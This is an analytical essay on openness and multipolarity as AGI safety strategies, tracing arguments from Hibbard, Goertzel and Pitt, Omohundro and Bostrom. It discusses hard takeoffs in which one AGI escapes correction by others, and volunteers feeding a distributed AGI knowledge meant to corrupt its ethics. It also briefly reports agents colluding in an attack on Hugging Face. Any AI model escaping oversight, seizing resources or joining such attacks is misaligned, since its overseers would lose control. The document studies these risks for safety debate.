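# Open and Multipolar AGI as a Safety Idea: From Early AGI Builders to OpenAI and SingularityNET

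## Openness, many AGIs and decentralization are three different ideas

Open and multipolar AGI is a proposal for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is a system that can do most intellectual tasks at human level or above. Supporters expect such a system to do less harm if its developers work in public and if many systems of comparable strength exist instead of one. Several researchers who were trying to build AGI made this case around 2010. OpenAI gave similar reasons when it started as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, and so did SingularityNET, a network founded in 2017 on which independent providers sell AI services. Critics answer that publication gives careless and malicious people access to powerful tools and leaves everyone less time for safety work.

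The proposal combines openness, a multipolar world and, in its later versions, decentralization. Each can exist without the other two, and an argument for one may not support the others.

### People and terms

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, chairs the AGI conference series and co-founded OpenCog, a project to build AGI as open-source software. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had been giving away the source code of his scientific visualization programs since 1989, and he brought the same idea to AI with *Open Source AI* (2008), presented at the first AGI conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the safety of AI that might far exceed human intelligence. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom,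 analyzed which kinds of openness might help and which might harm. Bostrom knew of no academic work that addressed the question directly, although Hibbard's paper had appeared eight years earlier.

The builders and the Singularity Institute once worked together. Hibbard recorded that Goertzel became the institute's director of research in early 2007. Under Goertzel, the institute sponsored OpenCog, but the partnership later ended. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) reported in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that the institute had come to prefer closed approaches to AGI development.

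Both camps kept Yudkowsky's coinage "Friendly AI", with a capital F, which means advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term to every AI able to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far beyond that point. The term describes how an AI behaves, whatever mechanism produces the behavior, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that he did not mean a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He also ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since he expected it to fail in the long run. Goertzel and Pitt shared the goal but said that nobody had specified it precisely, and they doubted that anyone could guarantee it.

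Much of the later disagreement depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, AI ability rises gradually enough for rivals and institutions to keep up. In a fast takeoff, it jumps too quickly for others to respond. Older sources usually call these "soft" and "hard" takeoffs, and they draw the line between them in different places. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), reports that Goertzel and his co-author Stephan Bugaj counted a takeoff as hard if it lasted months or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy set the limit at a few years, because even that might be too little time for society to react. An eighteen-month takeoff would therefore be hard by their definition but not by Goertzel and Bugaj's, so writers who seem to contradict each other about takeoff may be using different definitions.

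Sotala and Yampolskiy also doubted that a takeoff must proceed at a constant speed. If human work is the bottleneck in AI development and AI gradually takes over parts of it, halving the human share can at most double the pace, but cutting it to one percent could make development about a hundred times as fast as it was at the start. A slow takeoff can thus turn into a fast one after people have spent years getting used to slow progress.

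The speed of takeoff determines how many AGIs there can be. After a fast takeoff, the leading system may dominate before a second one reaches its level, even if other laboratories were close behind. Only a slow takeoff gives several systems time to develop alongside one another and limit each other's power.

### Telling the three ideas apart

Openness means making some part of AI work public, and the term is vague unless that part is specified. Bostrom distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and the goals of the organization, and called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions". A laboratory might publish its safety methods but keep its code secret, or publish all its code without disclosing its plans.

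Bostrom's 2016 list has no separate entry for open weights, the form of openness that later came to matter most. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone can run and modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that people often call such models "open source" although the release usually lacks the training data and the training pipeline. This matters for arguments from 2008, when Hibbard wanted a design that many people could read and search for errors. Outsiders who have only the weights can test the model, alter it and study its inner workings, but they cannot retrace how the developer made it.

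Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a company can open a closed model at any time, as Tse and colleagues note. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the safeguards in open-weight models are relatively easy to remove.

A multipolar world contains many AI systems or developers of comparable power, none of them dominant. In a unipolar world, one AI system, or whoever controls it, dominates. Neither term implies openness or secrecy, and a unipolar world is not always a tyranny. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, and he stresses that such an agency could let many people's wishes shape the future. It could also serve a small group. Someone can therefore want a single world authority over AGI and still oppose the capture of AGI by a small group.

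A system is decentralized when many independent parties run it under shared rules, with no single operator in charge. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt gave two examples. BitTorrent is a file-sharing network whose programs follow a common protocol and penalize those that take files without contributing. Bitcoin is a digital currency that uses cryptography to secure payments without a central bank. Both depend on most participants behaving as the design intends.

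Bitcoin keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain jointly. Later projects also used blockchains to store smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, for instance by releasing a payment once a job is complete. A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain. In AI networks that use tokens, holders can spend them, vote with them or stake them, which means locking them up as a deposit or a sign of support.

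AGI can be open without being multipolar. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a very large model, but running it takes a data center that only two or three firms can afford. Anyone may download the weights, but almost nobody can use them, and if one of those firms owns most of the hardware, the world is close to unipolar. This is plausible because, as Tse and colleagues observe, serving and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise. Bostrom had foreseen that once everyone shares the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their computing power and data.

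If five rival laboratories are about equally advanced and each keeps its code, weights and safety test results secret, the world is multipolar but closed. None of them can dictate to the others, and they may restrain one another, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them has looked for dangerous flaws or what it did about the ones it found.

In a third case, a thousand operators sell AI services over one blockchain. Smart contracts handle the payments, and no company can switch the network off. Buyers send in questions and receive answers without seeing the code or weights behind them. The network is decentralized and its payments are on public record, but every AI on it is closed. The network need not be multipolar either, since a single operator might own the only good service.

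People tend to confuse these ideas because one can help cause another. Bostrom expected open development to bring more actors close to the state of the art, which is a reasonable forecast where computing power is cheap. But openness may not have this effect if a model needs a data center, because few actors could then run it.

### Two dangers, and why one remedy does not fit both

The proposals respond to two dangers. One is that people will use AI to harm others, or that a small group will use it to rule them. The other is loss of control, in which AI acts in ways its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. Hibbard observed in 2008 that stories and debates usually depicted AI against humanity, and he urged readers to guard as well against AI "enabling a small group of humans to take dictatorial control". Bostrom made nearly the same distinction. His "control problem" is how to design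 AI that does what its designers intend, and his "political problem" is how to ensure that those whom AI empowers use it for the common good.

Solving either problem alone is not enough. A perfectly obedient AGI would be a catastrophe in the hands of a dictator, and a well-meaning public project could still build an AGI that disregards everything the public wants. As a small example of machines doing damage without malicious intent, Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which automated trading contributed. Such systems can act before a human supervisor can react. The distinction between malicious use and loss of control is now standard in policy work. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts malicious use in one category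 and possible loss of control in another, under malfunctions.

The danger from people could take the form of domination, if one group alone holds AGI, or proliferation, if this dangerous capability spreads to very many people and some misuse it. Publishing an AGI makes domination less likely and proliferation more likely. Hibbard conceded the risk of proliferation when he wrote that open-source AI may enable malicious and incompetent people to build harmful systems.

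Openness can also make loss of control more likely. If laboratories share their discoveries, none stays far ahead for long, so none can easily rule the rest. But if a laboratory with a narrow lead stops to check its work, a less careful competitor will pass it. This pressure to cut safety work in order to finish first is called a race dynamic. A cautious laboratory that works in secret, far ahead of everyone, has time to make its AGI safe, but if it succeeds, the rest of humanity depends on the good intentions of whoever runs it.

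Sotala and Yampolskiy add that avoiding catastrophe requires most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, to be safe, unless something stops the unsafe ones from doing considerable harm. This condition applies to any plan with many independent developers, so supporters of many AGIs have to explain what would stop the unsafe ones.

It is uncertain how much openness raises the risk of losing control. Tse and colleagues discuss misuse and accidents at length but leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights raises that risk more than a proprietary release would. Z.AI publishes open models, so it has an interest in the answer. Tse and colleagues also compare open and closed release of a finished model. Bostrom worried about a race among developers before release, so his argument could hold even if no downloaded model ever escaped control.

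### Main dates

- **March 2008:** Researchers hold the first AGI conference in Memphis, and Hibbard argues there for open-source AI.
- **February 2012:** Goertzel and Pitt publish their paper on open-source AGI.
- **December 2015:** OpenAI launches.
- **2016:** Bostrom issues his analysis of openness. In March, Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replies to the essay "Should AI Be Open?", which had raised the question of fast against slow takeoff.
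- **2017:** Goertzel and his partners launch SingularityNET.
- **2019:** OpenAI at first withholds the full version of its language model GPT-2, and sets up a profit-making arm.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes the weights of new language models, for the first time since GPT-2.
- **2026:** Concordia AI and Z.AI publish their framework for managing the risks of frontier open-weight models.

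## The case for open-source AGI, 2008 to 2012

Three short texts contain most of the early case for open-source AGI. The first is a paper Hibbard presented at a workshop of the 2008 AGI conference. According to the conference's paper list, David Hart and Goertzel introduced OpenCog at the same workshop. The second is Goertzel's 2010 blog post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The third is a 2012 paper by Goertzel and Pitt, which compares open and closed development in about a page. On a later web page, Goertzel referred readers to Hibbard's paper and the 2012 paper for the reasons behind open AI.

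Hibbard came to the subject through politics. He expected machines to do every job better than people, which would enrich the machines' owners and leave everyone else without an income. He argued that laws would have to change and might have to limit how people design AI. He thought an open design would discourage corruption, let many people look for errors and make the political debate more cooperative.

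Goertzel and Pitt cared more about how to build AGI than about whether it should be open. They said they would not argue rigorously for openness, but they believed "intuitively" that it was probably preferable and acknowledged qualitative arguments against it. Their case depends on six premises, though the numbering is not theirs. Hibbard did not share all six.

### The Scary Idea and the break with the Singularity Institute

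Goertzel wrote his 2010 post after supporters of the Singularity Institute filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail. He called their view the "Scary Idea", which holds that progressing toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

Goertzel could find no clear written argument for this, so he put one together from what he had heard and read, without quoting anyone. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values might soon lose them. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it. A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI not proven to be Friendly would probably produce a system that does not respect humanity's right to exist.

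He found the first step plausible but was not convinced of it. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have kept changing throughout history. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He had no strong opinion about the last step.

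This answer casts doubt on the Scary Idea but does not refute it. Goertzel's main complaint was that its supporters had shown that a disaster was possible and then treated it as likely. Someone who thinks that even a modest chance of extinction is too high could accept everything he wrote and still want him to stop. The disagreement matters for openness because, if the Scary Idea is right, publishing a workable design increases the number of people who could end humanity by accident.

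The institute had helped start OpenCog, the project its supporters now wanted to fail. Goertzel recalled that the institute and his company, Novamente LLC, jointly paid for OpenCog's launch in 2008, and that the project used code from Novamente's software. He was the institute's director of research, but OpenCog was the only work he directed there. Google's *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, a page listing programming projects, describes OpenCog as the umbrella for the institute's applied research.

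The connection weakened when Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fit its focus, and Goertzel gave up his title but stayed on as an adviser.

Goertzel and Pitt did not explain the institute's later preference for closed development, but Goertzel's 2010 post suggests a reason. He reasoned that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea should neither build AGI nor publish theories of how to build it, and should instead look for a design that can be proved good in advance. He said this was why the institute's researchers did no practical AGI work.

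The institute's description of its research fits his explanation. Its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that one of their main questions was how a program could keep rewriting its own code and still keep the same goal. They also wanted to prepare for a future team that would build Friendly AI, and a group with that plan would have little use for a public codebase in the meantime.

Someone at the institute gave a less principled explanation in an online discussion, saying that the institute had supported a software project and appointed Goertzel partly to look more credible to donors and academics, and that neither step had made much difference. Both explanations may be true.

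### Premise 1: Nobody can guarantee Friendliness

Yudkowsky hoped to design an AI that he could prove would stay friendly even as it kept changing itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg objected with a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he needed to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard sided with Legg. He argued that an AI's intentions exist in physical hardware, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. If no guarantee is possible, he concluded, the next best approach is for as many intelligent people as possible to examine the design for flaws.

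Goertzel had further doubts about proving an AGI safe. Any proof about a real machine depends on the current laws of physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that an AGI running on realistic hardware would always be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

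Goertzel's skepticism predated OpenCog. In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) examined Yudkowsky's plan to make friendliness to humans an AGI's highest goal and derive every other goal from it, including self-preservation. Goertzel believed that minds naturally put abstract values at the top and concrete ones below. Friendliness to one species is a concrete value, so he expected that an AGI would overturn this arrangement as it repeatedly rewrote itself. He admitted that his model of the mind was a hypothesis, and that he and Yudkowsky were both estimating the odds by intuition.

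Hibbard's argument against proof seems too strong. Engineers prove things about programs by assuming that the processor works as specified, and a proof of stable intentions could make a similar assumption. Such a conditional proof could still be useful. Goertzel came close to granting this when he suggested that "provably" might mean that safety follows from mathematics together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable.

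Even if the premise is true, it does not favor openness, because a closed team can also try to improve the odds without a guarantee. Hibbard had a better argument, which works whether or not a proof is possible. Proposed mathematical proofs often contain mistakes, and open publication is the best way to find them. If someone claimed to have a provably friendly design, outsiders would need both the proof and the design to check that they matched.

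### Premise 2: A ban would fail

Goertzel and Pitt imagined an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is coming fairly soon. Some countries might then ban the technology, but others would rush to develop it because the benefits would be obvious. Diplomats negotiate slowly, and a country could hide an AGI program much more easily than a nuclear test. A ban that some governments secretly broke might be worse than none, since it would leave the work to those least concerned with ethics.

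A ban before the Sputnik moment would require regulators to separate AGI from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and no test for this existed. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests and reached no definite conclusion. Goertzel and Pitt asked whether a government would really stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with better machine-learning code.

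They allowed one exception. If progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time to agree on treaties like those for nuclear weapons. They also acknowledged that policy had slowed nuclear power, but considered it a special case because it had modest economic benefits, a clear definition and immediate risks.

Goertzel and Pitt's argument is about bans, but governments can also take other measures, such as inspecting laboratories or requiring licenses. Hibbard wanted government involved. He criticized the Singularity Institute for demanding strict constraints on AI design while its longtime leader showed contempt for politics, and he asked who would enforce the constraints if governments did not. He thought openness would help citizens write good laws. Goertzel and Pitt expected the law to fail, so they looked for other ways to guide development.

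The claim that a country could hide its AGI program also depends on how much hardware AGI needs. It is plausible if clever programmers and ordinary computers are enough, but a project that needs an enormous data center is hard to conceal.

### Premise 3: Self-appointed elites cannot be trusted

Hibbard compared AI designers to elected officials and company directors, who act as agents for other people. Agents may serve their own interests instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. He argued that because superhuman AI will affect everyone, its designers and funders represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", and that the high stakes will create an intense temptation to abuse that position. He wanted the law to recognize this relationship and require transparency, including an open-source design.

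He also argued that the secrecy around nuclear and biological weapons was a poor model for AI. Those weapons can only kill and harm, so an elite that used them would destroy wealth and lose its legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would lose no productive capacity and would gain power. It could also use the AI to prevent anyone else from building their own.

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted any self-appointed group that claimed to know what was best for everyone, even if its members were "genuine saints", and had more faith in collective intelligence. In a later review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) understood him to favor heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with the work restricted to a small set of government-approved researchers.

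The public can supervise a laboratory without receiving a working copy of its AGI. Around 2010, when web forums debated open-source AGI, one critic suggested that trustworthy people could study the code in a controlled place and leave without it. The critic saw a risk even in this, because a project known to have an AGI would attract spies and attackers. Still, such an inspection would meet much of Hibbard's demand that agents not be able to hide their conduct from those they represent. Hibbard objected to elites who answer to nobody, but he relied on experts himself and wanted the U.S. National Academies to advise the government.

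Goertzel and Pitt asked whether there was a meaningful middle ground between open and closed development, but did not answer the question. They also considered an "AGI Nanny", a system of at least human-level intelligence, with the power to watch and police the world, that would block more advanced AGI until people understood it better. They wondered how such a system could come to power ethically, since whoever built and launched it would be the sort of elite they distrusted.

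### Premise 4: Public code gets more scrutiny

Goertzel and Pitt argued that closed projects rarely get as much criticism as public ones, and that outside theorists cannot find the specific flaws in a design they cannot see. This is the standard argument for open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond summarized it as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and called it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

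Hibbard offered his own experience as evidence. He had feared trouble when he first gave away his visualization software, but none came, and the users' generosity kept surprising him. A proprietary system in his university department had produced mistrust and technical problems. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it also concerns software whose errors do little damage.

Public scrutiny helps only if people actually examine the code, and OpenCog was a small project. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* records thirty participants at a developers' meeting in October 2008 and eleven students whom Google had paid to write code that summer. In the online discussion *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, a would-be contributor complained that key components remained the property of Novamente, so nobody could compile or run the public code. One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusation spurious and replied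 that the project had released all the major features and published instructions for compiling them.

The premise also conflicts with the first one. If a practical AGI is always somewhat unpredictable, as Goertzel suspected, then reading its code will not tell anyone how it will behave. Much of its behavior would come from experience. Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach ethics to OpenCog characters in a game world, so the ethics would be in what the characters learned. To find the flaws, outsiders would have to run the system and watch it.

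The forum critics' best point was that public code lets people launch an AGI as well as inspect it. When an open project is nearly finished, many groups decide separately whether its safety measures are good enough, whereas in a closed project one group decides. Each group can change the AGI's goals, and the hastiest acts first. Finding a bug helps only if everyone waits for the fix. Ordinary software has the same weakness, but a user who runs a faulty version mostly harms himself.

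### Premise 5: Secrecy does not keep malevolent people out

Goertzel and Pitt listed several ways a secret project can go wrong. Someone may subvert its leaders, or an outside party may take it by force. A member may defect for money, for power or because of a quarrel. They thought history offered plenty of examples, and they were skeptical of any group that claimed to be immune.

Their most important concession was that terrorists or other malevolent people could fork an open AGI project, copying its code and developing their own version, and make something "terribly dangerous and destructive". They said that nobody could rigorously weigh this danger against the dangers of a secret elite, because the comparison required too many assumptions. They concluded that neither approach was a panacea.

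A leak is usually not as bad as publication, though their comparison of the two approaches treated them as equal. A defector gives the design to one buyer, perhaps years after the work began, while publication gives it to everyone at once. Even imperfect secrecy can therefore delay the design's spread. How useful the delay is depends on whether the secret group spends it on safety work, and the distrust of elites in the third premise counts in favor of openness on this point.

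The forum debate was largely about forks, in which developers copy a project's code and continue it on their own. A defender of openness saw forks as a protection and cited LibreOffice, whose developers forked their office software because they feared that Oracle, which then controlled it, would mistreat the users. A critic replied that a fork helps people who lack good software but does not stop others from running harmful software. The defender answered that people with a good AI of their own could anticipate attacks and build defenses, while people facing a secret AI on somebody else's server would have nothing.

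The critic then named four conditions under which open code would prevent one group from pulling far ahead, and guessed the probability of each:

- AGI never reaches a point of explosive self-improvement (40 percent).
- Everyone has to share code, so no bad organization can combine public work with secret refinements (20 percent).
- Competing AIs stay in a stable balance of power at every stage (5 percent).
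- No AI can gain ability by giving up the stability of its goals (50 percent).

The guesses multiply to a chance of one in five hundred. The defender rejected most of the analysis, and no data supported the figures. The second condition is the hardest for open-source developers to meet, because they cannot make anyone else publish. A secretive competitor can use everything they publish as well as its own discoveries. The defender replied that openness also brings allies, because sharing requires a sacrifice and so shows good intentions, and that a large network of people who trust one another may outperform a secretive group.

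### Premise 6: Few terrorists can turn public knowledge into working technology

Goertzel and Pitt had one more reason to tolerate the risk of a malevolent fork. Information about many dangerous technologies is already public, but the many existing terrorist groups make little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt gave a sociological explanation, that the people who join terrorist groups are usually not the people who can turn published research into a working system.

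Goertzel and Pitt conceded that they could not estimate the strength of this effect, and that nobody really understands how safe the world is now, given what is already on the internet and in textbooks. The comparison is also flawed because published source code contains much of the engineering that a textbook leaves to the reader. An open project that works hard on documentation and easy installation removes the obstacle they were relying on. Their argument is therefore stronger for published theory than for a finished AGI that anyone can run.

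Hibbard feared incompetent builders as well as terrorists. He answered that benign and competent people should build AI faster, and that their AIs should then stop the harmful ones. This plan requires time. Hibbard expected a gradual approach to human-level AI, followed by years or even decades before an explosive rise in intelligence, because a mind has to learn through interaction with the world. He expected democratic governments, with much greater resources, to use that interval to win the race with an open design. He returned to the question of takeoff speed in his 2016 reply to critics.

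In 2010 Goertzel conceded more about the risks of AGI than he did in his 2012 paper with Pitt. He was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. He also saw a risk that such people would hastily turn early systems into a superhuman AGI that did harm of its own accord. He wanted to protect against both dangers, largely with more AGI, which could help keep dangerous people in check. He and Pitt later added the hope that a community of AGIs would correct members that went wrong.

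### Why sooner rather than later

The 2012 paper compares open and closed development only briefly. Goertzel and Pitt mainly proposed nine ways to make Friendliness more likely: give AGI the capacity for several kinds of ethical knowledge, teach it ethics in stages, give it stable and hierarchical goals, keep its early self-improvement slow and involve people in it, connect it closely to the worldwide network of humans and computers, build consensus among people who disagree, create a supportive community of AGIs, advance AGI software and ethical theory together, and develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

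Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the last proposal was somewhat ironic, since its purpose was to keep development slow. They reasoned that hardware and tools improve every year whether or not anyone works on AGI, so the same AGI design will advance more slowly if people start on it today than if they start ten years from now.

Goertzel and Pitt thought that in 2012 AGI work was too slow to get ahead of ethical theory, and they wanted to use that period before it ended. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years. After ten years it has grown 32-fold, so an experiment that once took a month takes about a day. Developers who start early make their mistakes at the slower pace and have time to think between experiments. If everyone waits, the first serious attempt may come when a careless group can make up for a poor understanding of AGI with sheer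 computing power.

The argument is reasonable if hardware improves at a fixed rate, but an early success could attract investors. They would then pay for faster hardware and more researchers, which would end the slow period sooner. Starting early also leaves less time to develop ethical theory before AGI arrives. The proposal makes sense mainly if researchers learn much more about AGI ethics from real systems than from theory.

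In 2010 Goertzel recommended building artificial toddlers, laboratory assistants, game characters and household robots, then studying their ethics and intelligence. Once scientists had a solid theory, humanity would decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, build an AGI Nanny or pause. But a pause works only if everyone able to continue agrees to stop. Goertzel and Pitt did not believe governments could enforce one, and an open-source project increases the number of people who would have to agree.

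## The case for many AGIs instead of one

If governments cannot stop every AGI project, there may be several AGIs, and some may behave badly. Goertzel and Pitt proposed a "mutually supportive community of AGIs" with roughly similar ethics, hoping that if one member went "off the rails", the rest would correct it. When OpenAI launched in 2015, Sam Altman similarly predicted that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor.

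Goertzel and Pitt summarize *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, as arguing that a population of roughly equally powerful agents can reduce the risks of advanced AGI. Goertzel and Pitt added the idea of equal power. Omohundro mainly wanted to explain why machines able to fight would prefer peace, and how they could keep it.

### Omohundro's social contract for machines

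Omohundro expected a mixed world of humans, AIs and hybrids, in which some AIs would be built to cooperate and others would not. He looked for rules that the participants could enforce themselves and that would hold up against malicious members, deception, collusion and accidental runaway.

Omohundro started from the resources that conflict wastes. A machine that can redesign its own body and has no rivals will become compact to save energy. A machine with a rival has a reason to make itself complicated, so that the rival must use resources to sense and predict it. If both do this, both waste resources, which he called "Mutually Assured Distraction", so each would gain from peace.

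Omohundro also thought that some weaker machines could survive beside stronger ones, because posing a hard problem takes less computation than solving it. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but may need an impractically long time to recover them from the product. A weak machine could protect itself with puzzles of this kind. The argument assumes that P is not equal to NP, an unproved conjecture which implies that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. It also assumes that the stronger machine needs to understand the weaker one before destroying it. On one slide, Omohundro himself asked whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins.

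Omohundro thought peace would still need enforcement, just as bodies need immune systems against cancer and societies need police and courts against criminals. In his future society, members would monitor one another and groups would enforce the rules. The groups would limit the power of any individual, prevent some kinds of collusion and punish members who refused to punish others. An AI could reveal its source code and goals to show that others can trust it. But people would need AIs to design such a system, he noted, and would first have to trust those AIs.

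### What the community needs

Goertzel and Pitt's version works only if the members have similar power, because a member stronger than all the others together can ignore them. The members also need broadly shared ethics, or they will not agree on which member has gone wrong.

Shared ethics protect people only if the ethics are good. A community of AGIs corrects members that depart from the majority, so if most had harmful aims, they would "correct" a Friendly one.

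The members must also be able to inspect one another. Goertzel and Pitt thought a system like Cyc would be ideal for this, because it stores all its knowledge as explicit logical statements in a standard vocabulary, so one copy could follow another's reasoning fairly easily. But they acknowledged that most AGI researchers doubt this method can produce advanced AGI with a realistic amount of computing power. Their own system, OpenCog, combined explicit logic with components that work more like neural networks. They expected translation between copies of OpenCog to be difficult, because each copy would learn its own concepts. They had designed a mechanism called Psynese that would let one copy put its thoughts into another's terms, but they had not yet built it. The leading AI systems of the 2020s store what they learn in the weights of neural networks, which makes inspection harder than it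 would be with Cyc.

Finally, the other AGIs need time to respond. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a society of AGIs is "no protection against a single member undergoing a 'hard takeoff'" while its ethics change, because the others would be powerless to defend their values. But they thought that if the AGIs were largely similar, a single member might struggle to take over the resources of the rest, which could still mount an "immune response". They also wanted every AGI to have a strong built-in motive to consult people and other AGIs before modifying itself, which would slow its improvement and make a sudden change for the worse less likely. An AGI without that motive could improve faster than the others, so the community would have to notice it early.

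Much depends on the response time. Suppose ten systems each have one unit of power. One starts to double its power at regular intervals, while the other nine do not grow and need 10 days to notice, agree and act.

- **Doubling every 30 days:** The growing system has 1.26 units when the others act, against their combined nine. They can stop it easily.
- **Doubling every 2 days:** It has doubled five times and has 32 units, more than three times as much as the nine together.

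The nine lose if the doubling time is shorter than about three days. Adding members helps little. A system that doubles its power every two days overtakes the combined power of nine equals in a little over six days and that of 99 equals in about 13, so having ten times as many systems delays this by only about a week. A community would do better to shorten its response time, which depends on how well the members can inspect one another. The example assumes that power can be added up and that the larger total wins, which may be wrong if defense is much easier than attack.

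### Members that share a flaw

Goertzel and Pitt also considered running OpenCog as a distributed system on volunteers' computers, where an unscrupulous person might feed it knowledge meant to corrupt its ethics. They compared this problem with those BitTorrent and Bitcoin face, since both networks stay healthy only while most of their nodes, the participating computers, follow the original design. They thought the chance that one individual could take over enough of a very large network was exceedingly small, though not zero.

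This comparison is good evidence that a network can withstand a few bad participants. It is weaker evidence about AGIs, because a BitTorrent program can measure how much another one uploads and a Bitcoin node can check a digital signature, but nobody has a comparable test for ethics. Having many nodes also doesn't protect against a mistake in the design, because every node that follows the design will repeat the mistake.

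A second illustration uses ten AGIs, each with a 10 percent chance of going wrong. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority of six or more will fail is about 0.015 percent. If all ten have the same design, with a 10 percent chance of a flaw that makes them all fail, they fail together 10 percent of the time and the community is no safer than a single AGI. Even a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw would raise the risk of losing the majority from about 0.015 percent to about 1 percent.

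Goertzel and Pitt's conditions conflict. AGIs that share ethics and can read one another's minds are likely to have similar designs, perhaps the same code, so their failures will not be independent. Similar systems may also cooperate to do harm, as in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to the evaluation organization METR.

The case for many AGIs depends mostly on whether they can correct one that goes wrong, because independence alone is not enough. If each of ten independent AGIs has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. Ten AGIs are much safer than one if the others can correct it, but much more dangerous if a single bad AGI can escape correction, as in a fast takeoff.

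### Bostrom's objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined multipolar outcomes partly because some people saw them as a way to control AI. He concluded that a society of competing superintelligences is "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting". The future under a single superintelligence depends almost entirely on its values, so it could be very good or very bad. With many superintelligences, competition also shapes the future and may produce an outcome none of them would have chosen.

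Bostrom analyzed a world with little regulation, strong property rights and cheap digital minds that arrive fairly quickly. The economist Robin Hanson had modeled this kind of world. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*, Hanson is perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

Bostrom's first worry was economic. If machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, wages fall to the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. Horses lost their work to cars and tractors in a similar way, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people can own capital, and the owners could become enormously rich. People can also vote for redistribution, and Bostrom thought a single country might support everyone on Earth with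 the share of its income that many countries now spend on foreign aid. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, was more optimistic about work. He predicted that smart machines would always complement human labor, although many people would have to find different jobs.

The second worry was population growth. For most of history, human numbers grew until most people had barely enough to live on. A digital mind can copy itself in minutes, so a population of them could quickly use up all the available hardware, and income per mind would fall to subsistence level. Strong property rights would partly protect groups that limited their own numbers, but redistribution would weaken that protection because the fastest-copying groups would claim more and more of the shared wealth. Preventing the fall to subsistence would take a limit on copying that binds every competitor, which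 is hard to enforce without something like a single world authority.

Bostrom also feared what competition would do to the minds themselves. Employers might copy their most compliant workers and delete the copies at the end of each day. Over time, minds that do nothing but work could displace those that enjoy music, play or friendship. If consciousness turned out to be inefficient, we could end up with an advanced economy in which nobody experiences anything, which he called "A Disneyland without children". He thought nobody could rule out these possibilities, but he allowed that joyful eagerness might be the most productive state of mind.

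None of these outcomes requires an AGI to misbehave. Wages could collapse and human interests could lose their importance even if every AGI obeyed the law, respected property and treated its neighbors fairly. A community that only corrects rule-breakers would then have no reason to intervene. Goertzel and Pitt's proposal addresses a misbehaving member but does not solve Bostrom's problem of harmful competition.

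His last objection was that a multipolar world might only postpone rule by a single power. Even after a peaceful first transition, a second breakthrough could give one power a decisive advantage. For example, if the first superintelligences were emulations, software copies of human brains, they might invent a much better kind of AI, and whoever had it first could take over.

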